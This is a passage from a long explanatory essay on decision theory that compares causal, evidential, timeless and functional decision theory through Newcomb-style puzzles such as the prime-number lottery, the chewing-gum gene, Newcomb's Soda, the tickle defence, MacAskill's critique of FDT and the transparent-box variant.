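Some readers of the problem were tempted to take both boxes by the idea that their decision could influence whether the number was prime. One of them chose both on this premise, which he called absurd-sounding. Gardner warned against this mistake. The number 1033 is prime, so anyone who sees it and takes both boxes collects $1,001,000, and the Predictor has made one of its rare errors.

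### What the match tells you

To see who does best overall, Soares assumes that the Predictor writes the lottery's number on the slip whenever it can do so without spoiling its own forecast. Suppose also that the Predictor is perfect and half of all lottery numbers are composite. Over many days, the three agents then do as follows:

| | Days when the lottery draws a composite number | Days when the lottery draws a prime | Average |
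|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Numbers match, takes both, $2,001,000 | Numbers differ, takes both, $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | Numbers match, takes both, $2,001,000 | Numbers differ, takes one, $1,000,000 | $1,500,500 |
| FDT | Numbers differ, takes one, $3,000,000 | Numbers match, takes one, $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The evidential agent takes both boxes when the numbers match but only one when they differ. If the lottery draws a prime, the Predictor has to put a different prime in her box, because if the numbers matched, she would take both boxes and make the forecast wrong.

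The obvious objection is that you are choosing only for today, not for many days, and you can see that today's numbers match. On days with a match, the evidential agent gets $2,001,000 and the FDT agent gets $1,000,000. One reader of *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* asked how two-boxing could be a bad decision if nearly everyone who does it in this situation ends up with twice as much.

The two groups see a match on different days. The FDT agent sees one only when the lottery has drawn a prime, so a match is bad news for her, but about a draw she couldn't have influenced. If she were someone who always takes both boxes, the lottery would still have drawn that prime, but the slip would have had a composite number on it and she would have gone home with $1,000. With the red and blue boxes, too, the Predictor's way of handing things out made a choice seem to affect a random event. Another reader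 explained that losing the lottery is bad luck, while losing the Predictor's million is your own fault, and the reader who had raised the objection was convinced.

The answer depends on what happens on the other days. A commenter on Soares's analysis suggested that the Predictor might wait whenever it couldn't match the lottery's number, so nobody would ever play without a match. If the lottery pays only people who are playing, someone who takes both boxes gets $2,001,000 each time she plays, while someone who takes one gets $1,000,000. Her procedure doesn't affect any draw, but it determines which draws she gets to play for, so she should take both. If the lottery pays her every day whether she plays or not, she loses this advantage and should take one.

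Soares's ranking also depends on how the Predictor chooses among numbers that would make its forecast correct. It could always give the evidential agent a prime that differed from the lottery's number, and she would then take one box every day and do as well as the FDT agent. Yudkowsky stipulated that the Predictor picks its number independently of the lottery, but this can't be quite right for someone whose choice depends on whether the two numbers match, since the Predictor must sometimes avoid the lottery's number to forecast her correctly.

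### Supposing that a computation had another output

The FDT agent supposes that her procedure has a different output while 1033 is still prime. The procedure's output and the primality of 1033 are both facts about computations, so she needs a reason to vary one and keep the other. In a causal diagram, the arrows tell you what to recompute when you set a node by hand, but mathematics has no such arrows. Logical proof can't replace them, at least not in a simple way. If she can prove that her procedure outputs "one box" and that 1033 is prime, then she can prove that each is true if and only if the other is, even though her decision has nothing to do with 1033.

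The standard philosophical account of counterfactuals, which Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed around 1970, doesn't help either. You look at the possible worlds most like ours in which the supposition is true, and see what else is true there. If the supposition is true in no possible world, the counterfactual is automatically true. So it would be true that if your procedure had output "both", box B would have been empty, and also true that it would have been full. An agent can't use such counterfactuals to choose between her options.

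Philosophers call counterfactuals with impossible suppositions *counterpossibles*. Some, such as Daniel Nolan in the 1990s, have proposed adding impossible worlds to the possible ones so that not all counterpossibles are true. Work on their logic continues, for example in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). But besides rules for reasoning from one counterpossible to another, a decision-maker needs to know which impossible world goes with each of her options and how much money is in the box there.

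Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, write that a satisfactory theory of this kind of reasoning "does not yet exist." They start with a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Given a complete enough description of that world, every action except the one the agent will take has probability zero, and a probability conditional on a zero-probability event is undefined. The expected values of the other actions are therefore undefined under EDT.

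Making the agent uncertain about what it will do avoids the zeros, but the results can still be wrong. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays scrambled its circuits. If it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset. The better action may then look worse, because the agent treats the damage as a result of the action when the damage may have caused it.

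### If 91 were prime

Arbital offers a partial guide to imagining impossible things. If you have to imagine that 91 is prime, you should at least imagine that it is always prime. Someone who hasn't noticed that 91 = 7 × 13 can suppose that it is prime without seeing anything wrong, but she can see at once that it can't be prime on Monday and composite on Tuesday.

Arbital applies this to an election in which about 900 people decide whether to vote by using nearly the same procedure as you. Before you have decided, you can suppose that the procedure will output "don't vote", because you don't yet know that this is impossible. It is worse to suppose that it outputs "don't vote" for you and "vote" for everyone else, since anyone can see that one computation can't do both. You should therefore imagine all those votes moving together. (A causal decision theorist would give the same reply as in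 Andy's case.)

This advice is to apply a supposition consistently, but it doesn't specify how far the consequences go. If 91 were prime, 7 × 13 would have to equal some other number, or multiplication would have to work differently, and either change would spread to the rest of arithmetic. You can avoid reaching a contradiction only by not following these changes through. Someone quick at arithmetic sees the contradiction almost immediately, while someone slower can go on supposing for longer. A theory that relies on ignorance of the contradiction therefore risks making the right choice between two boxes depend on how soon you notice it, which would be odd.

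Similar questions arise about your decision procedure. If it had a different output, so would an exact copy. It is less clear whether the output would also differ for a program that reached the same answer by a shortcut, or for one that differed from yours in a single line that rarely mattered. People can usually say what they would expect in a particular case and draw the diagram to match. A general theory would have to derive those answers from a description of the programs.

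### Proofs that defeat themselves

One way to make the idea exact is to assume the output and see what can be proved from it. A proof-based agent looks for proofs that a given choice would bring a given payoff, then makes the choice with the best payoff it has found. Arbital notes that these agents can run as code and play games like the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

The difficulty is that in ordinary logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Suppose a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It begins by looking for a proof of this statement: "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0." If it finds a proof, it takes the five. The statement sounds false, since the ten is worth $10, but it is provable:

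1. Suppose the statement has a proof. The program will find it and take the five.
2. The program then gets $5, so the part about the five is true.
3. The program doesn't take the ten, so the part about the ten is true as well, because its "if" is false.
4. So if the statement has a proof, it is true.

This reasoning can be written as a proof in the program's own logic. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system of this sort can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. So the proof exists, and a program that searches long enough finds it and takes the five.

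Researchers call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, and the statement is true in the logician's sense. But the agent needed to work out what the ten would be worth if taken, and the proof shows only that the agent won't take it.

One remedy is to have the program immediately take any option it can prove it won't take. If its logic is sound, it can never find such a proof, so the argument above fails. This helps in simple problems, but according to Arbital, the proof-based method still has strange edge cases and only sometimes captures what people mean by these suppositions.

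The alternative is Yudkowsky's method of adding the outputs of computations to a causal diagram, as he did for Andy. Arbital also acknowledges that there is no general algorithm for building such diagrams, and that it isn't clear they can represent anything more complicated than one algorithm running in two places. It reasonably adds that many discussions of CDT also take their counterfactuals for granted. But causal decision theorists can at least draw on a long tradition of working out what would happen if a switch were in a different position.

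### Another output or another past

The blog post *Causal Decision Theory Violates Physics* suggests imagining that you were physically different at an earlier time, which might avoid the need to imagine impossible mathematics. Its example is a deterministic robot named Hal, who stands in a road and shoots a man named Adam. To ask what would have happened if Hal hadn't shot Adam, you have to say what stopped Hal. A car might have hit him, his finger might have jammed, or his program might have forbidden killing.

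The right alternative to imagine depends on why you are asking. To judge whether Hal is to blame, you imagine him deliberately holding fire, which a deterministic robot would do only if its program or surroundings had been different. The post treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If a deterministic agent had chosen differently, something about it would already have been different when the Predictor examined it, so the Predictor would have made a different forecast.

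The post originally presented this as the reasoning behind FDT. Its author added a correction after a reader, Jesse Clifton, pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares suppose a different mathematical output, not a different earlier state. The author still thinks it is sounder to vary the earlier state.

It has a clear advantage in the lottery problem because it keeps 1033 prime without any special rule. Arithmetic would be the same even if the agent had a different past. The Predictor would have examined a different sort of person and written a different number, while the lottery would presumably still have drawn the number it actually drew.

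But the two methods can give different answers. Suppose aliens who have never had contact with Earth built a machine that runs your decision procedure. The machine would choose differently if the procedure had a different output, but not if you had merely been different yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares think your choice and the machine's are linked, like the human and alien calculators, and supposing that your past had been different can't explain that link.

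You also have to decide which differences in the past to allow. The post compares Newcomb's problem to the case of a smoker who collapses. Her doctors find that her lungs are pale and say that if her lungs had been black, she would have had cancer. This is sensible, but nobody would try to prevent cancer by bleaching a patient's lungs. Likewise, if a Predictor bases its prediction on your place of birth, and people born elsewhere usually take one box, the most likely way for you to have been a one-boxer may be to have been born elsewhere. The method would then recommend taking one box in order to have been born elsewhere. To avoid this, it needs a rule that changes how you reason and keeps the rest of your history fixed, which isn't much easier to state than the rule that FDT lacks.

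The post's title is also an overstatement. The post argues that CDT involves imagining a contradiction, because the agent acts differently while its past and the laws of physics stay the same. But Lewis's small miracle answers this objection, as it did in Andy's case.

### May you choose the rule that pays?

Nobody can observe what would have happened if she had decided otherwise, so Yudkowsky proposes that an agent should pick whichever rule for counterfactuals gives rewarding results when she uses it to make decisions. No observation could disprove the belief that the Allies would still have won the Second World War if a black hole had swallowed the Solar System in 1933, but Yudkowsky doesn't see what good it would do anyone to hold it.

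Arbital defends the same freedom. We can check whether most people have eight legs by looking at them, but we can't check what would have happened by looking at alternative Earths, because there are none. People who use the causal rule can agree with those who use the timeless rule that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody else would have. When the two rules give different answers, a causal decision theorist can't simply call the timeless answer false, because the dispute is about which rule to use.

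This freedom doesn't permit wishful thinking, because a rule is judged by what its users actually receive. If you adopted a rule on which box B would be full whatever you did, you would take both boxes and get $1,000. On Arbital's account, the rule should also be simple and coherent, which excludes one made up of a separate exception for every awkward case.

The more serious objection is that the argument is circular. A rule serves you well if you do better with it than you would have done with another, and "would have done" is itself a counterfactual. If we evaluate each rule by its own counterfactuals, both pass, because the causal rule holds the contents of the box fixed while the timeless rule lets them vary.

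The winnings may do little to persuade someone who starts from the causal rule, such as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. He grants that nearly everyone who takes one box ends up with a million dollars, but he still considers them irrational because they would have had $1,000 more if they had taken both. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike him, judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent.

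You could try to escape the circle by comparing how much money real people end up with. That works well if you are designing an agent, and Soares and Fallenstein say explicitly that they want a procedure for artificial agents. But a designer's answer depends on when she does her work. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players are identical agents, and a designer writing the program that both will run should make it cooperate. If the copy has already been made and she can alter only one of the two, they accept CDT's conclusion that she should make that one defect.

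The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats this as the main source of the disagreement. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the two camps disagree about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. If FDT is a theory of what to build or commit to, it can appeal to results without circular reasoning. But it then needs a further argument that someone already standing in front of the boxes, who built nothing and made no commitment, should choose what the designer would have wanted.

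The lottery problem shows why you can't make that argument just by counting money. EDT agents are about a million dollars richer than FDT agents if you count only the days when the numbers match, but FDT agents are ahead if you count every day. Soares counts every day because he thinks how you decide affects which days bring a match, and that is already a judgment about what would have happened if you had decided differently.

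## Gum, soda and a gene: fixed facts that a choice reveals but does not settle

A choice can be good evidence about a fixed fact without influencing it. The evidential agent in the lottery problem took both boxes because doing so was a sign that 1033 was composite. Philosophers usually discuss such signs with medical examples, in which a gene causes both an illness and a taste for some habit. Yudkowsky thinks timeless control extends to what the Predictor put in box B, which your decision procedure determines, but not to which genes you have, however much your choices reveal about them.

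### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

In Yudkowsky's main example, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before they are 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and it reports the death rates for carriers and non-carriers separately:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
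| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Whether or not you have the gene, you are less likely to die if you chew gum. A laboratory test suggests that this is because the saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that form abscesses. The gene makes people susceptible to abscesses, and natural selection has given its carriers a taste for gum, which partly protects them. Chewers die more often than non-chewers only because more of them carry the gene.

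The two sets of figures can't both be right, because no mixture of 89% and 8% averages 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% averages 10%. The example works just as well with figures that fit the table. Suppose half of all people carry the gene, and that 90% of carriers chew gum but only 10% of non-carriers do. Then 90% of chewers are carriers, as are 10% of people who don't chew, and the death rates are:

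Chewers: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

Everyone else: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

You don't know whether you have the gene. A naive evidential agent, who treats his own choice as the same sort of evidence as anyone else's, avoids gum because learning that he had chewed it would raise his estimate of his chance of dying from 19.8% to 80.9%.

A causal agent gives himself a 50% chance of having the gene whatever he does, because chewing gum can't alter his genes:

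Chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

Don't chew: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

He chews, which lowers his risk by 6.5 percentage points. He would chew whatever probability he gave to having the gene, because chewing lowers the risk by 3 points for someone who lacks it and by 10 points for someone who has it.

Nearly everyone who hears the example sides with the causal agent. The usual complaint against EDT, which Arbital endorses, is that it leads to "an irrational policy of managing the news". Yudkowsky adds that experience could prove the evidential agent wrong. Suppose the abscesses were painful rather than fatal and could develop on any day. An evidential agent without the gene avoids gum because she expects chewing to go with frequent abscesses. If she chewed gum for a few months as an experiment, she would get even fewer abscesses than before.

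Cases like this are known as Solomon's problem, after a version that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this often lose their thrones. Uncharismatic kings are more likely to do it, and their subjects rebel because of their sneaky and ignoble bearing, not because of the affairs. In another common version, a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Yudkowsky prefers gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and people often answer from that knowledge instead of from the story.

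### The gene selects the procedure

In Yudkowsky's timeless diagram of the gum case, carriers of the gene run a decision procedure that outputs "chew", and non-carriers run a different one that outputs "avoid". The gene has one arrow to the person's throat and another to the person's choice, where it selects which of the two outputs the person acts on.

No arrow runs from the gene to either procedure's output, or from either output to the gene. Your genes may determine which calculation you carry out, but they don't determine its result, just as choosing which sum to enter into a calculator doesn't change the answer to that sum. Neither output affects who carries the gene.

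Suppose a timeless agent is a carrier but doesn't know it, and wonders whether to avoid gum. She imagines that the procedure she is running outputs "avoid". Everyone else who runs it then avoids gum too. If half the population are carriers, the overall death rate rises from 50% to 55%, because carriers now die at a rate of 99% instead of 89%. The number of carriers stays the same, and avoiding gum is no longer a sign of good genes, since everyone does it. The agent therefore chews gum.

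The naive evidential agent thinks that if he avoided gum, he would probably lack the gene. Yudkowsky objects that the agent is imagining one carrier deciding differently while all the other carriers, who run the same procedure, decide as before. He earlier accused Bob of the same kind of inconsistency for imagining that Bob and his copy could make different choices from each other.

I don't think the accusation works against the evidential agent. He is asking what he would believe on learning that he had avoided gum, not imagining how the world would be if he had chosen differently. People who avoid gum usually lack the gene, so he can consistently believe that he would probably lack it too. The better objection is that this belief gives him no reason to avoid gum, because his choice doesn't affect whether he has the gene.

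### Why anyone still avoids gum

Yudkowsky raises a difficulty for his own example. If everyone reasoned causally, they would all start chewing gum as soon as the second study came out, and chewing would no longer be a sign of anything. If only some people had read the study, all of those readers would chew, so chewing would reveal nothing about their genes.

To keep the correlation, he imagines a world where humans evolved to reason like naive evidential agents. About 50,000 years ago, their first statisticians drew accurate tables of medical outcomes on cave walls, and people gave up gum to convince themselves that they lacked the gene. Giving up gum harmed carriers so much that a mutation spread only among them, making them reason differently and chew gum again. The correlation can now last even though everyone knows the statistics, because it comes from a difference in how people reason.

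This preserves the correlation but creates another problem. Anyone who knows the history and how she reasons can work out whether she has the gene before she decides whether to chew gum.

The same problem arises in Arbital's example, where a parasite makes people fonder of cats and you have to decide whether to pet a cat that a vet has declared free of the parasite. FDT assumes that an agent knows her own algorithm, so if infected people reason or value things differently, she should already have taken that into account.

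Arbital gets around this by supposing that evidential and timeless agents both face the choice. A reliable source announces that, by pure chance, the parasite has infected 10% of the agents in this sample who are the type to refuse to pet the cat, and 20% of those who are the type to pet it. A timeless agent pets the cat, because her group's higher infection rate is an accident and refusing wouldn't cure anyone. Arbital lists it as an open problem to describe a more realistic timeless agent, one who doesn't fully know her own algorithm.

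The difficulty also matters for real decisions. If you chew gum because you have read both studies, your choice may be weak evidence about your genes, since the statistics come mostly from people who chewed out of habit.

### Newcomb's Soda

In another of Yudkowsky's cases, you are about to take part in a clinical trial in which a pseudo-random algorithm gives half the participants Chocolate Soda and the other half Vanilla Soda. Chocolate Soda produces a strong desire for chocolate ice cream and Vanilla Soda a strong desire for vanilla, but you can't detect either desire by introspection. After drinking your soda, you choose between the two ice creams.

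Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda will receive $1,000,000 after the trial, whatever they eat. Everyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of the earlier participants who chose chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda. The expected winnings are:

| | EDT | CDT and TDT |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate ice cream | $900,000 | $500,000 |
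| Vanilla ice cream | $101,000 | $501,000 |

The EDT figures are the same as for Newcomb's problem with a Predictor that is right 90% of the time, so a naive evidential agent eats chocolate. CDT recommends vanilla for the extra $1,000, just as it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

TDT also recommends vanilla, although it recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. The assignment of sodas did not depend on how anyone would decide. If all the participants reasoned their way to vanilla, half of them would still have drunk the Chocolate Soda, and they would average $501,000, compared with $500,000 if they all reasoned their way to chocolate. In Newcomb's problem, if everyone's reasoning led to one box instead of two, the average would rise from $101,000 to $900,000, because the Predictor would have filled more boxes.

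Before he drinks the soda, the evidential agent would gladly commit himself to eating vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda he will get. Once he has drunk it, he values chocolate at $799,000 more than vanilla. Yudkowsky compares him to the causal agent who wants to commit to one box before the scan and to take both afterwards.

The evidential agent can say that the same choice is evidence of different things at different times, just as the causal agent said that it has different effects. Yudkowsky thinks it would be unfair to accept one excuse and reject the other. A causal decision theorist won't think it fair to treat the two alike, because he thinks choices should be made for their effects, not for what they reveal.

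Yudkowsky tried both problems on four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. One took both boxes and chose vanilla. The other three took one box and also chose vanilla, although one of them first said chocolate. Four people are too few to generalize from, but their answers show that someone can find one-boxing attractive without reasoning like an evidential agent.

This is also a problem for Nozick's 1993 proposal that people weigh evidential and causal value together, so that in Newcomb's problem a large evidential gain outweighs a small causal loss. With these figures, any evidential weight above 0.125% favours one box. But the soda case has the same gains and losses, so any fixed weighting that favours one box also favours chocolate over vanilla.

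### Nozick's question

Nozick recommended taking both boxes in his original 1969 paper. But in cases with the structure of Solomon's problem, even one-boxers generally agree that you should choose the dominant act, the one that is better whichever way the hidden fact turns out. Nozick asked them what difference between those cases and Newcomb's problem justifies rejecting the dominant act in Newcomb's problem. He didn't think it would prove him right if they had no answer. Anyone who uses the gum case to persuade one-boxers to take both boxes also has to explain why the right answer seems so much clearer in the gum case than in Newcomb's problem.

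In timeless decision theory, the forecast depends on the output of your decision procedure and the gene doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a good predictor models the agent and reasons about what she will do, whereas a lesion that causes cancer does not. You can coherently imagine your chance of cancer staying the same whether or not you smoke, but you shouldn't imagine the forecast staying the same whether you take one box or two.

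Causal decision theorists generally answer that there is no relevant difference. Gibbard and Harper wrote that Newcomb's problem has "the same structure as the case of Solomon". In both, something you can no longer affect has already settled whether you get the large prize, and you can only take or leave a small one. They concluded that a rational agent can't consistently take one box and also smoke in the lesion case. On their view, you have to either take both boxes and smoke, as CDT recommends, or take one box and not smoke, as EDT recommends. TDT and FDT instead recommend taking one box and smoking.

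Yudkowsky thinks even a causal agent should see a difference. The causal agent would gladly commit to taking one box before the scan, but he never has a reason to commit to avoiding gum. In the soda trial, committing early to chocolate would gain him nothing and lose him $1,000.

This difference means the cases are not alike in every respect. But, as with the rewriting program, it concerns only the time before the scan, and the causal agent has to choose after the scan.

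One-boxers can't defend their choice only by pointing to their winnings, because people who avoid gum also do better than people who chew it. Yudkowsky replies that a carrier who chews may wish she had different genes, but not that she had decided differently, since avoiding gum would have made her worse off. He thinks Rachel has reason to wish she had decided differently, though she would say this was true only before the psychologist's forecast.

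### The tickle defence

Some evidential decision theorists deny that their theory implies you should avoid gum. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed their argument, known as the *tickle defence*, in the 1980s. If the gene makes people chew gum by giving them a craving for it, you can notice the craving (the "tickle") before you choose. You can infer from the craving that you probably have the gene, and giving in to it provides no further evidence.

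The table shows how this works. Suppose 90% of people with the craving are carriers, and so are 10% of people without it:

| | Risk if you chew | Risk if you don't |
|---|---|---|
| You notice a craving | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| You notice none | 16.1% | 19.8% |

Once you know whether you have the craving, chewing is better news than not chewing. The gap between 80.9% and 19.8% comes from comparing people who have the craving with people who don't, and you already know which group you are in.

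Yudkowsky illustrates the same point with a gene that makes people like grapes and also makes them burst into flames. If you want some grapes, you might as well eat them, because wanting them is already evidence that you have the gene.

People don't notice every influence on their choices, and the soda case specifies that this one goes unnoticed. For such cases Eells proposed a *meta-tickle defence*, in which you treat your first, tentative decision as the evidence. If you first lean toward chocolate, you become 90% confident that you drank the Chocolate Soda, so chocolate is worth $900,000 and vanilla $901,000. You switch to vanilla. This lowers your confidence to 10%, but vanilla is still worth $1,000 more, so you stay with it. Yudkowsky points out that the process is complicated and may never settle in some problems.

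The same steps lead to two-boxing. If you lean toward one box, you become confident that box B is full, and then taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. Eells accepted this conclusion, which counted in favour of his argument because most decision theorists at the time thought two-boxing was rational. Yudkowsky would like a version of EDT that recommends chewing gum and taking one box, but he says nobody has given a rule for when the defence applies.

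An evidential theorist could try to distinguish the gum case from the boxes. The gene affects what you do through your inclinations, so once you know your inclinations, your final choice is no further evidence about the gene. But a good Predictor forecasts where your thinking will end. If you lean toward one box and then switch to two, she will usually have foreseen the switch, so your final choice remains evidence about the box. On this version, EDT agrees with TDT about both the gum and the boxes.

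The two theories still disagree if a gene or a soda stays correlated with your final choice after you account for everything you can notice about yourself. An evidential agent should then eat the chocolate ice cream. A timeless agent still eats vanilla, because being unable to explain the correlation away gives her no more control over it.

### Holding an arm in cold water

People sometimes act to obtain a good sign, whether or not they ought to. The psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky reported an experiment on this in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies* (1984). They asked 38 students to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it. The students then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and were told in a short talk that people are born with one of two types of heart, and that one type goes with better health and a longer life.

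Half the students heard that people with the healthy type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that such people can bear it for less time. Then all the students put an arm in the water again.

Keeping an arm in cold water doesn't change the type of heart you were born with, but about 70% of the students changed their times in the direction that suggested a healthy heart. Students who had heard that a long time was a good sign tended to hold out longer, and the others tended to give up sooner. Only nine of the 38 said afterwards that they had tried to change their times.

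The tickle defence would predict these denials. If you know that you kept your arm in the water to look healthy, the extra seconds are no evidence about your heart. They can reassure you only if you don't notice why you stayed in, so the students may have been deceiving themselves as well as seeking good news.

The students' behaviour looks more like naive evidential reasoning than the answers of Yudkowsky's friends do, but the friends were thinking openly about a stated problem, while most of the students apparently didn't realise what they were doing. The experiment is evidence that signs can motivate people, but not that acting for the sake of a sign is rational, since enduring the cold for longer did not change a student's heart.

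### Predictors who read the gene

The timeless answer to Nozick depends on distinguishing processes that respond to your reasoning from those that are only correlated with it. The philosopher William MacAskill criticizes this distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He is writing about FDT, but his arguments apply equally to TDT.

MacAskill first points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve following their reasoning. The Predictor might know that you are Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box while the English take two. She might know how you behaved in the past, or have painted one box your favourite colour. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such predictions as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for having the theory, because people drawn to one-boxing didn't seem to be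 motivated by the thought that the Predictor was simulating them.

Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who had read a draft of the essay, agrees in the comments that FDT takes both boxes more often than he would like, but he isn't sure that one-boxing is right when the Predictor uses such crude methods. The soda case gives some support to his doubt, because people who take one box but eat vanilla apparently care about why the correlation holds as well as how strong it is.

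MacAskill's second argument is about where the boundary falls between a physical cause and a prediction. Suppose a gene inclines people to take one box and also, through some physical process, causes there to be money in box B. FDT says to take both boxes, as in the gum case. Now suppose instead that another person looks at the gene and puts in the money if she sees that it will make you a one-boxer. MacAskill expects a follower of FDT to switch to one-boxing because someone is now making a prediction. But it seems arbitrary that passing the gene's influence through another person should matter so much, since she might be very simple-minded or only half understand what she was doing.

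A follower of FDT doesn't have to accept that description. What matters on the timeless view is whether the box would have had different contents if your procedure had a different output, and the presence of another person doesn't settle that:

| How the million gets into box B | Do the contents depend on your procedure's output? | Timeless choice |
|---|---|---|
| The gene triggers a machine | No | Both boxes |
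| Someone reads the gene and follows a fixed rule | No | Both boxes |
| Someone reads the gene and knows what earlier carriers took | Yes, to the extent that they reasoned as you do | One box, if the dependence is strong enough |
| Someone works out how carriers' reasoning will end | Yes | One box |

The third row is less obvious than the others. Suppose the gene selects a decision procedure, as in the gum diagram, and earlier carriers ran the same procedure on the same problem. If that procedure had output "both", they would have taken both boxes, and the person who studied them would have expected you to do the same. Her forecast therefore depended on the output of your procedure, even though she used only statistics.

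Demski makes a similar point about the Scots. Perhaps 10% of them read a certain fairy tale as children, and it affects how they think about such choices. If you are one of them and had reasoned your way to a different answer, the rest of that 10% might have done so too, but a change that small might not alter the Predictor's view of Scots in general. So you could have a little timeless control over the prediction of a Predictor who goes by your place of birth, if she learned the pattern from people who reasoned as you do, but it could easily be too little to matter.

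### Does the verdict jump?

MacAskill also imagines a long series of cases in which the physical process that puts money in the box gradually becomes more complicated, until it amounts to a Predictor thinking about you. FDT recommends taking both boxes early in the series and only one at the end. Somewhere in between, a tiny physical change must switch the recommendation, which he finds very implausible.

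Demski answers that sudden switches in recommendation are normal in any theory that compares expected values. If one option is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, the theory recommends the second, and a very small change could reverse that. CDT has such switches too. Suppose a coin decides whether your choice causes the money to appear or is merely correlated with it. As the coin becomes more biased, CDT's recommendation changes at some exact point.

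The arithmetic for Newcomb's problem supports him. As before, let *c* be the probability that the forecast follows your reasoning. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if *c* exceeds 0.001. The recommendation therefore changes from one box at *c* = 0.0011 to both boxes at *c* = 0.0009, but the wrong choice would lose you only $100 on average in either case.

This deals with cases where you are unsure what the process is doing. It helps less if you know every physical detail and still can't say whether the process counts as following your reasoning, because then you aren't uncertain about any fact that *c* could measure. A defender of FDT would have to say that dependence comes in degrees, so that a half-formed Predictor depends partly on your procedure, and explain how to measure the degree. Causal decision theorists have their own hard cases about what causes what, but they can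 usually point to the physical change that makes the difference, such as a wire that does or doesn't reach the lamp.

### When two processes are the same computation

MacAskill's deepest objection is that no fact settles whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one. For 5 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 8 and the foreign one shows −8.

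The foreign calculator may add the numbers and then reverse the sign, in which case the two calculators run different algorithms. Or people in that country may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the calculators run the same algorithm and use different notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that the rest depends on how we choose to read the displays. If he is right, whether a Predictor ran your algorithm also depends on how we read her results. Under FDT, you should then take one box on one reading and both on another.

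The calculators alone don't establish that much. However you read the minus sign, both displays depend on the sum of 5 and 3, and you can work out either from the other. Similarly, suppose a Predictor simulates you and, as a private code, writes "both" whenever the simulation takes one box. If she remembers her code when she fills the box, its contents depend on your reasoning just as they would if she wrote plain English. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such differences, since they say the calculators in their own comparison may differ in design.

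MacAskill has a version of the objection that is harder to answer. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if you can match its physical states to the algorithm's steps. With enough freedom in the matching, many processes run many algorithms at once. Some part of the American economy might match your decision procedure. If you supposed that your procedure had a different output, you would also have to suppose a different economy, and your choice between two boxes might depend on the effect on wages.

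Demski concedes that this is a big challenge for FDT, and that a satisfactory account of computation must not have this result. In mitigation, he notes that FDT's suppositions are well defined in one simple model, where agents reason by looking for proofs. Bayesians already accept that people can reasonably start with different probabilities, so they may be able to accept some subjectivity about what depends on what, though he admits that more indeterminacy is worse than less. He also thinks we need facts about computation for other purposes. For example, if suffering depends on which computations a brain performs, we need there to be a fact about which ones it performs.

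That last reply gives people who already believe in such facts a reason to expect an account of them, but doesn't provide one. On almost any reasonable account, the Predictor's forecast would depend on your procedure if it came from an exact copy or careful simulation, while the soda assignment would not. The details of the account would matter more for the Scots who read the fairy tale. To decide how many boxes to take, you would need to know how closely their reasoning resembled yours, and FDT does not yet include a way to measure that.

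## A box you can see into

In the cases so far, the agent chooses without knowing the fact that matters most to her, such as what box B holds or which soda she drank. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem that removes this ignorance, and they credit it to Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. If it is, her decision seems to have nothing left to settle.

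### What the Predictor forecasts

You might react differently to a full box than to an empty one, so the rule for filling box B must specify which reaction counts. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the Predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that you would leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. She ignores what you would do on seeing box B empty.

A *policy* is a plan that gives an act for each thing you might see. Here there are four:

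| If you see box B full | If you see box B empty | Winnings with a perfect Predictor | Average if she is right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | $0 | $10,010 |

With the first policy, for example, you find the million 99% of the time and an empty box 1% of the time, so you get 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 on average, and no other policy does better.

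A looser rule would leave some results undefined. In Wolfgang Schwarz's version, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a demon fills box B for people she expects to take one box, whatever they see. If someone would take both boxes when box B is full and only box B when it is empty, her prediction is wrong whether or not she fills it. If he would do the reverse, her prediction is right either way. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid both problems by having the Predictor consider only one of the two situations.

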